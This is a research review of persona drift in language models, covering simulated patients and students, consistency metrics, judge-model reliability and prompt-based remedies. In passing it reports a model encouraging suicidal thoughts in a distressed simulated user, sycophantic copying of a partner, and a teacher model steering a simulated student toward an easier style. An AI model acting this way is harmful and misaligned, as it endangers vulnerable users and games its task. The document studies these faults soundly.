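# Training language models to keep a specified persona and values through long conversations

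## Personas, value profiles and why models drift from them

Persona drift occurs when a language model departs further from its assigned character as a conversation goes on. The standard example is a simulated patient. A developer tells a model to play someone with clinical depression, but after a therapist offers a few sympathetic replies, the patient becomes hopeful and starts making plans. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe such patients as instantly "cured". One response is to train the model further, adjusting the numerical weights that determine its behaviour until it stays in character.

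*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly simulated patients recover. Seven models were given the profiles of depressed patients, under two existing prompting methods, and each talked with a therapist model. Another model then sorted the patients' messages into three stages: a stuck, repetitive account of the problem, a more reflective transition, and a real change of outlook. The simulated patients left the problem stage by about their third message, while over 40% of the human patients were still in it through sixteen messages. The human conversations were acted or crowd-sourced, so the 40% is not a clinical rate, but the gap is wide. Twenty mental health professionals who compared the openings of simulated conversations also remarked that the patients proposed coping strategies too early.

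People already teach with simulated patients. The practice tool in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) offers students thirty of them, including Peter, a 21-year-old who insists on ending therapy after a few sessions. If Peter changes his mind as soon as the student says something kind, the student gets no practice in handling a difficult ending. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) argues that the educational value of a simulated patient depends on psychologically coherent behaviour as well as fluent language. *PatientAct* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria, and its instructions list a client who resolves core issues within one session as a red flag for artificiality. *Eeyore* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to simulate depression, with experts guiding the choice of data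 and the later tuning.

Makers of simulated students have the same need. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* that usability tests become meaningless if a simulated beginner starts to answer like an expert. Developers also train other AI systems by having them practice with simulated people, and drift can corrupt that training. Abdulhai and colleagues recall an earlier project in which a teacher model could easily talk a simulated student into a learning style that was easier to teach. Companies that offer role-play characters also want them to stay in character, as do people who configure an assistant for themselves, for instance as a Socratic tutor that asks questions and withholds the answers.

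### Terms, and three separate faults

A persona is a description of who the model is to be in a conversation: facts, traits, manner and beliefs. A value profile is a statement of what the model is to treat as important, and how strongly, such as candour well above tact. Developers usually put either one in the system prompt, a text that stands before the first message of the conversation. A turn is one message by one speaker; some studies count in rounds, and a round is a message plus the reply to it. The context is everything the model has as input when it produces its next reply. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write this as

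r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

where r_t is the reply in round t, p the persona, h_{t−1} all the earlier rounds and u_t the latest message from the user. The persona p keeps its length while the history h grows.

Where the persona appears in the context may matter, as well as whether it appears at all. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an agent whose persona lost its privileged system-level position, though the conversation still contained a representation of it. An agent can therefore have its persona in context without enacting it.

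"Inconsistency" covers three faults that a trainer has to keep apart, since a model can commit one and be free of the others.

A model's reply may contradict its assigned profile. In a sample dialogue from Abdulhai and colleagues, the persona is Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and manages sustainability at a brewery. But in his first reply, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue.

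A reply may contradict the speaker's earlier statements without contradicting the profile. For example, a patient whose profile doesn't mention siblings might mention a sister in one turn and claim to be an only child ten turns later. A reply may also agree with earlier statements but have no basis in the profile, as when Ethan goes on to describe a cliff rescue that is consistent with his first reply.

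The last fault is fading into a generic manner, even though no single line is false. Another persona in the same collection, Deborah, is a former teacher from West Virginia who sings in a Methodist choir and leans towards moderate conservatism. In one reply, she thanks her partner for sharing a passion for nature and calls it inspiring. The LLM judge correctly found no contradiction, but almost any persona could have produced the line. A persona that has become completely generic can therefore still get a perfect score on a measure that counts only contradictions.

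### Two directions of drift

Studies of "persona drift" describe movement in two opposite directions, and authors often cite them together.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned seven models eight fictional characters, among them Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the vampire Lestat, and ran conversations of over 100 rounds. They used the same models without a persona as a baseline. The models became less faithful to their characters as the conversations went on. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the characters' known traits and towards the baseline's answers. The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, and found 41% fewer by the final round. The models drifted back towards their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic, and did so faster when the user asked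 for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character about itself.

Models can also drift in the opposite direction, away from their default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when nobody has assigned another one. This persona comes from post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a usable product. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of three models while they played up to 275 roles and while they behaved normally. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal behaviour to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which one can track a model during a conversation. Models stayed close to their default when users asked coding and how-to questions. They moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one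 conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

Both sets of results fit the same pattern, in which practical requests pull a model towards its default. This weakens the Gaston persona but reinforces the assistant persona. The remedies conflict, however, because movement along the axis changes how readily a model takes on other roles. Anchoring a model to the assistant end is therefore likely to make it worse at playing a depressed patient. The claim that a method "reduces persona drift" is ambiguous unless it specifies which persona the method is meant to preserve.

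### Proposed causes

The most cited explanation, from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, is that the system prompt loses its share of attention. They let two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt from a set of 100. At each round, they replaced the latest user message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program that checked, for example, whether it was in French. Averaged over 200 conversations, adherence to the system prompt fell significantly within eight rounds. Many of the prompts were plain instructions about language or format and described no character, so the paper's term "instruction drift" suits the test better than "persona drift", the term used in an earlier version titled *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*.

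To look for a mechanism, Li and colleagues turned to attention, the operation by which a model weighs all earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) as it produces the next one. The weights add up to one, so the share that falls on the system prompt is

π(t) = α_{t,1} + α_{t,2} + … + α_{t,|s|}

where α_{t,i} is the weight on token i when the context holds t tokens, and |s| is the length of the system prompt. If attention spread evenly, π(t) would equal |s|/t and decline smoothly, whoever was speaking. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B they found something else. Within one reply the share stayed nearly flat, and it dropped sharply from one reply to the next, after the other speaker's message had come in. They offer a geometric account for a simplified model: the model's own text stays within a narrow region of its internal space, close to the prompt, and text from outside widens that region.

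Li and colleagues observed that attention to the system prompt and adherence to it fell together, and they present the causal link as a hypothesis. Their best support for it is that forcing more attention onto the system prompt improved adherence, though it somewhat reduced the model's general knowledge. Attention can therefore affect adherence, but ordinary drift could still have other causes.

Later work doesn't settle whether models drift because the conversation dilutes the persona text. The conversations of Luz de Araujo and colleagues fitted well inside every model's context window, so the persona text was always available to the model. They offer dilution of that text as "one plausible explanation" but do not test it. Leins and colleagues found drift in more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, over 28-turn conversations in which the model played a student with ADHD.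 Putting the full persona back into the context at intervals slowed the drift by a little over a third. If dilution were the only cause, the effect might have been larger, although each fresh copy stayed in the context for only one reply. Drift in the depressed patients is harder to explain by dilution, because there is little conversation to dilute the persona text by a patient's third message.

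A second possible cause of drift is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. A language model continues the text in front of it, and after ten bland replies, another bland one is the natural continuation. The closest evidence comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that as conversations grew longer, two of their models agreed less with their personas and more with their own previous lines. The rise is striking because a longer history contains more lines to contradict. They suggest that replies that have left the persona tend to agree with one another, as Ethan's rescue stories do, but this is a guess about a correlation. They did not run a direct test, which would replace the model's off-persona replies with faithful ones midway through a conversation and check whether the later replies recover.

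Models also drift towards the other speaker. Li and colleagues checked whether their agent had started to follow its conversation partner's system prompt, which it had never seen, and its score on that prompt rose over the rounds. In a cruder case, Deborah's partner wrote of finding solace in the parks and trails of the Duluth area, and Deborah's next reply repeated the sentence word for word, though her profile puts her in Fayetteville, West Virginia. Leins and colleagues connect this tendency with sycophancy, a habit of agreeing that models acquire when training rewards the answers people like, but say only that it "may compound" drift. Sycophancy is well documented, but how much it contributes to drift is unknown. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that experiments with two models mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of the models on each other. Their own user messages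 came from a fixed list, so there was no second character to copy, but fidelity still fell. Drift can therefore happen without agreement with a partner, though such agreement can speed it up.

The fourth explanation is that post-training favours cheerful helpfulness. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, pushes models into overly cheerful personas that clash with depressed or disagreeable characters. Hoang and colleagues also say that safety training makes depressive speech harder to produce. In a small sample from Abdulhai and colleagues, the judge rated 99% of Qwen3-32B's lines as consistent with the persona when the model played a friendly conversation partner, but only 46% when it played a patient. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 97% and 64%. Conversation length alone can hardly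 explain such a gap, so the content of the persona is the likely cause.

This is still a hypothesis. Patients are also harder to judge, and neither team compared a model before and after post-training on the same patient. Lu and colleagues found that the assistant direction already exists in models before post-training, where it is associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, so part of the pull may come from pretraining text.

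Of the four explanations, cheerfulness seems the best for the patient who recovers in three messages, while dilution or self-imitation seems better for a character who gradually fades over a hundred rounds. Short training conversations may be enough to shift a strong prior against gloomy characters, but drift that builds up with length requires long ones.

### The training methods and where they came from

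Supervised fine-tuning is one of the three main tools trainers have. It adjusts the model's weights to make the replies in example conversations more probable. The model learns from existing text, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies with the better one marked, or on single replies labelled good or bad. It makes the preferred kind of reply more probable and the other kind less probable.

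In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring function gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. When the model generates a whole conversation for scoring (a rollout), its early replies become part of the context for its later ones, as they do in real use.

Dialogue models contradicted themselves about their personas well before today's language models did. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. When asked where it lived in slightly different words, it answered Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England. To fix this, the paper introduced a speaker embedding, a list of numbers learned from each person's past messages and fed into the network at every word. People could not read such a persona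 or write one by hand. PersonaChat, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2018, instead described each persona in a few plain sentences, and crowd workers chatted in character. By 2021 Nie and colleagues were collecting human labels for contradictions in dialogue, and in 2023 Shea and Yu used such labels as rewards for reinforcement learning on a fixed set of conversations. Because these labels were costly, there were few of them. In 2025 Abdulhai and colleagues replaced the annotators with an LLM judge that scored each line the model produced during training. The cost of human labels no longer limited the number of rewards, but the results now depended on what the judge counted as consistent.

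## Measuring consistency before and after training

Abdulhai and colleagues use three measures of persona stability, each of which detects a different fault, so whether training has made a persona more stable depends on the measure. All three rely on a judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which compares a reference text x with a reply y and returns J(x, y) = 1 if they are consistent and 0 otherwise. Only the simulated person's replies, r_1 to r_T, count towards the scores.

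### Three measures and a worked example

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that the judge finds in agreement with the persona description P:

C_prompt = (1/T) × [J(P, r_1) + J(P, r_2) + … + J(P, r_T)]

The judge receives only the persona and a single reply. It first states what the speaker means and then gives a verdict. Without the rest of the conversation, it can't check whether the reply answered the question, so a patient who ignored the therapist and recited symptoms could get full marks.

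Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with the same speaker's earlier ones:

C_line = (1/(T−1)) × Σ_{t=2…T} min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)

The sum starts at the second reply because the first has no earlier reply to contradict. Because the score takes the minimum, a reply that conflicts with any earlier one scores 0, even if it agrees with all the others. In practice, the judge is given the conversation so far, without the persona, and lists the earlier lines that clash with the new reply, which takes less computation than comparing every pair.

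For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes K = 5 multiple-choice questions from the persona, each with five options and a correct answer a_k. The model playing the persona answers them at each point t in the conversation, and the judge marks its answers â_{t,k}:

C_QA = (1/(TK)) × Σ_t Σ_k J(a_k, â_{t,k})

A model that guessed would score about 0.2.

An invented dialogue shows the arithmetic. Nora's profile describes a 41-year-old night-shift nurse who has been depressed since her divorce and sleeps badly. It doesn't mention brothers or sisters. She gives a therapist five replies:

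| | Reply | Agrees with profile | Agrees with all earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 | "I got about three hours last night." | 1 | – |
| r_2 | "My sister rang on Sunday. I let it ring." | 1 | 1 |
| r_3 | "I don't really cook any more." | 1 | 1 |
| r_4 | "The office is quiet, at least. Nine to five, and nobody talks to me." | 0 | 1 |
| r_5 | "I was an only child, so I'm used to it." | 1 | 0 |

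The fourth reply contradicts the profile, so prompt-to-line consistency is 4/5 = 0.8. The fifth reply contradicts the second, so line-to-line consistency is 3/4 = 0.75. If the formula averaged over earlier replies instead of taking the minimum, the fifth reply would get 0.75 for agreeing with three of the four, and the conversation would score 0.94. Suppose the model also answers five questions about Nora after each reply, and gets her job wrong after the fourth and fifth. It then scores 23/25 = 0.92.

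None of the formulas accounts for when errors occur. A conversation of sixty replies scores 0.9 on prompt-to-line consistency whether six errors are scattered through it or the last six replies all leave the persona, but only the second case is drift. Detecting drift requires comparing conversations of different lengths, as Abdulhai and colleagues do, or scoring early and late replies separately.

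### How line-to-line scores can rise as the persona fades

If Nora had presented herself as a cheerful office worker from the start and kept to that story, her line-to-line score would be 1 and her prompt-to-line score close to 0. The line-to-line score can also rise as a conversation gets longer, even if the speaker leaves the persona midway. Suppose Nora contradicts herself twice while changing character and then stays in the new one. She scores 7/9, or 0.78, after ten replies and 57/59, or 0.97, after sixty, because the later replies all agree with one another.

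That calculation assumes that the later replies don't contradict what she said while she was still in character. The minimum in the formula should catch such contradictions, since one early mention of the night shift would count against every later mention of the office. The score therefore rises mainly when the early replies made few claims that could be contradicted, when the speaker broke character immediately, or when the judge overlooks an old line in a long history.

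Generic replies have the same effect, because thanking someone for sharing contradicts nothing. Repetition also has this effect. Deborah, the West Virginian who copied her partner's sentence about Duluth, used it in three consecutive replies. The judge marked all three as contradicting her profile, but they agree perfectly with each other. A trainer who used line-to-line consistency alone as a reward would reinforce this behaviour.

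### How untrained models score

Abdulhai and colleagues applied the measures to about 39,000 lines of dialogue from three small models, in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. They also applied them to a sample of 30 conversations from two larger models. The models played a student with a fixed learning style, a patient in therapy, or a partner in open conversation. Each cell below lists prompt-to-line, line-to-line and question-and-answer consistency, in that order.

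| Model | Student | Patient | Conversation partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.511 / 0.928 / 0.870 | 0.665 / 0.984 / 0.854 | 0.871 / 0.900 / 0.780 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.728 / 0.975 / 0.892 | 0.863 / 0.964 / 0.810 | 0.955 / 0.984 / 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 / 0.800 / 0.867 | 0.657 / 0.681 / 0.779 | 0.619 / 0.992 / 0.752 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.973 / 0.987 / 0.893 | 0.459 / 0.892 / 0.767 | 0.989 / 0.990 / 0.804 |
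| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.946 / 0.999 / 0.913 | 0.639 / 0.891 / 0.771 | 0.974 / 0.992 / 0.852 |

Larger models are more consistent when playing students and conversation partners, but not patients. From the 8B to the 70B Llama, prompt-to-line consistency rises from 0.619 to 0.974 in open conversation but falls from 0.657 to 0.639 for patients. Qwen3-32B's low patient score, 0.459, is imprecise because it averages a small number of conversations that varied widely (standard deviation 0.310). The gap between this score and its score as a conversation partner is still far too wide to be due to chance.

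Mistral 7B, a small model, has the best score in the table for playing a patient. Abdulhai and colleagues note that Llama 8B's dialogue was more varied than Mistral's, and suggest that this variety partly explains its lower scores. A model that gives few specifics has fewer chances to be inconsistent. Ranking models by these scores can therefore favour the blander one, and scores could also rise after training because a model has become blander.

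Two of the measures can differ widely. When Gemma played a student, only half of its lines fit the assigned learning style, but 93% fit its earlier lines.

### Whether people agree with the judge

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited thirty annotators. Most had education beyond high school, and no expertise was required. The study had 75 questions, 45 on dialogue from the three small models before training and 30 on dialogue from trained models. For each question, the annotators read the persona, the conversation so far and one line, then rated the line's consistency from 1 to 6. The researchers counted ratings of 4 or above as consistent.

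They report raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would produce. The correction matters when most lines are fine. Two raters who each call 90% of lines consistent, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

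| Task | Judge and people: prompt-to-line | Judge and people: line-to-line | Judge and people: question-and-answer | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 74.6% (κ 0.504) | 94.3% (κ 0.470) | 49.6% (κ 0.504) | 71.3% (κ 0.213) |
| Student | 90.0% (κ 0.697) | 89.8% (κ 0.713) | 71.9% (κ 0.459) | 70.8% (κ 0.242) |
| Patient | 88.2% (κ 0.453) | 89.8% (κ 0.671) | 78.2% (κ 0.444) | 74.9% (κ 0.259) |

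These figures come from the paper's tables, which give an average kappa of 0.552 between the judge and people and 0.303 among people. The paper's running text gives 0.400 and 0.063 instead. In both versions, agreement is higher between the judge and people than among people, but the values differ enough that anyone citing the study should say which version they are using. The tables also list 49.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.504 for question-and-answer consistency in open conversation, although kappa can never exceed the raw agreement it is computed from. The percentages and kappas must therefore be based on different comparisons, so small differences between cells mean little.

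Abdulhai and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is more reliable than human raters seems too strong. They say they tested the judge's agreement with the human consensus, which is easier to agree with than another individual because it averages out individual slips. A fair comparison would measure how well one left-out person agrees with the same consensus. The judge's advantage also disappears on the question-and-answer items, where people agreed with each other (kappa = 0.497) about as much as they agreed with the judge.

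The low agreement among people matters more to a trainer, because it means "consistent with the persona" is a vague instruction. Narrower questions seem to help. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators marked 100 pairs of responses against a checklist of pass-or-fail items, without knowing which response came from a model with a persona. Their kappa was 0.619, and the judge's agreement with them was similar, between 0.596 and 0.700. The study used different material from Abdulhai and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

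Some of the sample verdicts that Abdulhai and colleagues publish are plainly wrong. In the student task, the judge should end with YES if a line contradicts the persona. One student, whose learning style is to connect ideas across subjects, links Zeus to Greek tragedy, justice and Stoic philosophy. Three times, the judge explains that the reply fits this style but still ends with YES, so the conversation scores 0.4 when the judge's reasoning would give 1.0. Another student, who is supposed to learn by proposing case studies, proposes none in five replies of general remarks about Napoleon, yet scores 1.0.

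The patient samples contain subtler errors. Alex, an IT technician with imposter syndrome, says he feels that "one wrong move and everything will come crashing down". The judge labels this out of character on the grounds that Alex attributes his success to luck and would not fear catastrophe. Fear of exposure is a central part of imposter syndrome, so the line fits him. These samples suggest that the judge's errors account for some of the shortfall in the patient scores. There are too few samples to give an error rate, however, and the judge's agreement with people on prompt-to-line consistency was around 90% for both students and patients.

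*PersonaEval* (2025) gives another reason to check judges. It tested whether language models could tell from a dialogue which character was speaking, which any judge of role-play must be able to do. The best model was right 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Stronger models have appeared since, but Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024.

### Repeated questions and embedding distance

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift without a judge. Before the conversation starts, they ask the model three questions in its role: what values or principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of life. They ask the same questions again at set points during the conversation. Each time they use a separate copy of the context, so that the questions and answers don't enter the conversation itself. An embedding model then turns each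 answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Drift on question d at turn t is

Drift_d(t) = 1 − cos(E(A_d(0)), E(A_d(t)))

where A_d(0) is the answer before the conversation, A_d(t) the answer at turn t, E the embedding, and cos the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way and can in theory reach 2. The measure is cheap, needs no criteria written for each persona, and puts the same question at every point, so a change of topic can't remove the opportunity to answer.

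The drift measure's units are hard to interpret. When Luo and Laban changed how the models received the conversation history, average drift fell by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and the question. The largest reduction was 0.75 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect by the usual conventions but doesn't show what changed in the answers. The measure is also valid only if paraphrases get nearly the same vector and real changes of character don't. An answer that differs from the first by one "not" may still have a vector close to that of the first.

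The measure compares the model's answers with its own first answer, so it detects whether they change, not whether they fit the specified persona. A model that misread its persona at the start and stayed consistent would score 0. A simulated patient whose motives shifted for a good reason during a long conversation would be counted as drifting.

Luo and Laban used human annotators and a judge to identify echoing, in which a speaker takes over the partner's role. In one of their examples, a worried client starts advising the adviser to draw up a budget. Two trained annotators agreed on 92% of 200 conversations (kappa 0.72). Compared with their labels, the judge was right in 97% of the cases it flagged and missed about one in seven cases of echoing. Like the checklist, this test measures something specific, and people found it easier to agree on.

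*PICon* (2026) instead makes the questions harder. It links them logically, as an interrogator would, on the premise that separate questions miss hidden contradictions. For example, it might ask Nora where she works, when her shift ends, and then who was at home at that hour. Unlike Abdulhai and colleagues, it also checks whether the persona's claims agree with facts about the real world and whether the persona gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

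### Observer rating scales

Some researchers now assess simulated students with psychological questionnaires designed for an observer to fill in about another person. Leins and colleagues took 18 symptoms from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales and scored each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. After every four turns, four judge models rated only those turns and were not told which persona the student had. A single judge was quite reliable (an intraclass correlation of 0.899, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the average of the four reached 0.973. In conversations without corrective prompts, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, 24 turns later.

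This instrument detects the fault that prompt-to-line consistency misses. A student with severe ADHD who talks calmly about an ordinary school day may not contradict his profile in any single line, but an observer who looks for distraction and restlessness will give him a low score. The scale also measures how strongly the model expresses the persona, which a yes-or-no verdict can't. However, it needs a validated questionnaire for the trait, and while one exists for ADHD, there is none for a persona such as a brewery manager from Wisconsin.

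Judge models' ratings on the scale match those of human experts, at least on simple material. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists rated 20 short, standalone accounts of a working day, and their average ratings agreed almost perfectly with the models' average ratings (intraclass correlation 0.95). In conversations, however, the judge models agreed less with one another as time went on. Their correlation fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, so the ratings are least certain late in a conversation, when a trainer most needs them.

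### Knowing the persona and showing it

*Stable Personas* also had the simulated people fill in the questionnaire about themselves, and these self-ratings did not show the drift that appeared in the observers' ratings. Seven models took part in 18-turn conversations with a neutral listener. On a scale from 0 to 36, models with a strong ADHD persona rated themselves 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while the observers' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For moderate personas, the self-rating was 16.8 at both points, while the observers' rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8.

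When a model is asked about its persona's concentration, the question brings up the topic, and the model can find the answer in the persona description, which is still in the context. In free conversation, the model has to bring up the trait by itself. A model can therefore pass the question-and-answer measure of Abdulhai and colleagues by looking up the answers, because the quiz prompt contains the whole persona, followed by the conversation so far and the question. When playing a patient, Qwen3-32B answered 77% of the questions correctly, but the judge accepted only 46% of its lines.

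Self-ratings can fail to distinguish models with a persona from models without one. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told some models only "You are a student". These models rated their own ADHD symptoms at 18.2 on average, almost the same as the 18.0 for models given a moderate ADHD persona. Observers who read the models' accounts of a school day rated the first group at 4.4 and the second at 16.6. Part of the difference in the observers' ratings comes from the task, since only the models with an ADHD persona had instructions to write about ADHD.

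Studies of models' general personality traits have found similar results. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable self-descriptions did not consistently predict what they did in tasks. The relation was in the direction expected from human research in only 45 to 62% of cases, depending on the trait. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) raises the objection that most such studies use the Big Five, a set of broad traits that predicts particular actions only weakly in people as well, so the mismatch might come from the questionnaire rather than the models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) partly answers this objection. It turned questionnaire statements into closely matching scenarios, had people verify the match, and still found across 25 models that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly.

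Falling observer scores are also ambiguous, because observers can rate only what comes up. A conversation that begins with lessons and homework may move on to dinner, where a short attention span has less chance to show. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* tested how much this matters. In one condition, a model played a friend who asked open questions about the school day. In the other, the friend's nine messages were scripted and covered three school situations in random order, each with two fixed follow-up questions. Observers rated each third of the conversation separately. For students with a strong ADHD persona, the score fell by 4.0 points out of 36 in the open conversations and by 0.1 in the scripted ones.

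The script may have kept the persona active, or it may only have given it regular occasions to appear. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues warn that a tight script can mechanically elicit the traits it is meant to test. Trainers can use scripted prompts at fixed points to test whether the model can still produce the behaviour, and open conversation to test whether it does so unprompted. A model that does well only with the script can still express the persona but tends not to without a prompt.

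### A minimal protocol

A fair comparison uses the same test before and after training, with personas that don't appear in the training data. Abdulhai and colleagues generated new conversations for their final test but reused the existing personas, so we can't tell from their scores whether the model learned to follow personas in general or only became familiar with these. The test should include personas that conflict with the model's cheerful defaults, because an average over easy personas would hide the failures seen when models play patients.

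The number of conversations matters more than published tests suggest. Scores in the patient task commonly vary by 0.2 to 0.3 between conversations. With a standard deviation of 0.25, estimating the difference between two models to within ±0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 190 conversations per model. Conversations with the same persona tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of conversations with different personas.

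Evaluators should test conversations of several lengths, including some much longer than those in training, and score early, middle and late replies separately. At fixed points, they can ask the model the same questions in a copy of the conversation to check what it can still report about its persona. They can also rate the surrounding replies in the original conversation to see what the model expresses without being asked about its persona.

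The test should include at least one judge other than the one that supplied the reward in training, because a model trained to satisfy one judge may have learned that judge's mistakes. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) evaluated a trained role-play model with GPT-5.1, then repeated the scoring with Gemini 3 Pro and found the same ranking of methods. Two human annotators also scored 200 queries, and their scores correlated with GPT-5.1's at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as closely as with each other's (0.88).

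Human checks need more than one rater, ideally people who had no part in the project. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their judge with one of the authors on 50 dialogue ratings. The two agreed exactly on 64% and were within one point of each other, on a five-point scale, on 94%. That is enough to detect a broken judge, but with only one rater, we can't tell whether judge errors caused the remaining disagreement. The raters should answer specific questions, see the same text as the judge, and read replies from both the untrained and the trained model, because training may produce kinds of replies that the judge hasn't been tested on.

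Finally, the test needs a measure of responsiveness that takes the whole conversation into account. Henry, a construction manager in the patient samples, hides his feelings behind jokes. After four rounds of questioning he admits that he is afraid of being "exposed", and the judge marks the line as inconsistent, though a therapist might call it progress. Abdulhai and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, grade their trained models on qualities such as adaptivity and understanding of the partner, but they report no such grades for the untrained model. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether training made the simulated patients less responsive.

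## Deciding whether training is needed

Developers can slow persona drift without changing a model's weights. The simplest remedies add text to the conversation. More complex ones use a second model to write corrections, or alter the model's internal computations as it replies. Training makes sense only if it does better than these remedies, so developers should compare the trained model with an untrained one that has the best prompt they can write.

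### Adding text to the conversation

Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of added text in 1,200 conversations between a simulated student with ADHD and a friend. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played the student, with either strong or moderate symptoms. Each model played each symptom level 25 times under each of six conditions. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's, and judge models rated the visible symptoms every four turns.

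The simplest text was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt and reflect it naturally. The second repeated the whole persona description. The researchers tried both on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, and on an adaptive one, which added the text whenever the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points from its level at turn 4. In a fifth condition, a monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with the turn 4 level, symptom by symptom, and wrote two to four sentences of advice for the current situation. The sixth condition added no text. Each text stayed in the context for a single reply, and the friend never saw it.

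| Added text | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Change per four turns, after turn 8 | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
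| Behaviour-specific advice, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

All five interventions slowed the drift without stopping it. The percentages come from a statistical model of the period after turn 8, when the first added text could take effect. Over the whole conversation, students with behaviour-specific advice still lost 7.7 points, 61% less than the 19.9 lost by students with no help. The advised students lost about six of their 7.7 points before the first advice arrived. Starting the corrections earlier might therefore help more than improving them, but the study didn't test this.

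Adaptive timing brought no clear gain over the fixed schedule. The two differed by 0.11 points per four turns, well within the noise, and the adaptive schedule typically used four or five prompts, while the fixed schedule always used three. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the reminder in the pooled data, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant for strong or moderate symptoms alone. The reminder had no significant effect on moderate symptoms.

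The 87% is harder to interpret because the last condition added several things at once: another model, a view of the latest messages, ratings of individual symptoms, and freshly written advice. Leins and colleagues didn't test a version with a fixed schedule, so they can't say which addition mattered. The monitor also used the same 18 symptoms as the judges. A student who mentions fidgeting because the monitor has just prompted it will score well even if the remark sounds forced, and nobody rated how natural the conversations were. The target was the student's own behaviour at turn 4, so the monitor would also have preserved a poor start.

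This condition also needed the most extra model calls, about 31 for 14 replies. Each of four judges gave seven ratings, and the monitor was called a median of three times. A single judge was nearly as reliable as the panel and would reduce the total to about ten calls.

The effect of the simpler texts faded quickly. Between ratings, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points if the full persona was repeated and fell by an average of 5.2 if it wasn't. This difference is somewhat inflated because the second group includes the steep drop at the start. But each repetition reached only one of the two student replies that the judges rated next. Leins and colleagues did not test placing the persona immediately before every reply, which a developer could still do with little compute. Their closest test used five repetitions instead of three and ended with nearly the same score, 13.6 against 13.2.

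Repetition has also worked in longer conversations, though with simpler instructions. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 rules that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or avoiding a certain word. The researchers inserted one reply that broke the rule shortly before the end of a conversation, applied a remedy over the next few rounds, and checked the final reply. Without a remedy, Gemma 2 27B followed the rule in 74% of ten-round conversations and 32% of fifty-round ones. Restating the rule after each failure, which took about 30 tokens, raised these figures to 79% and 76%.

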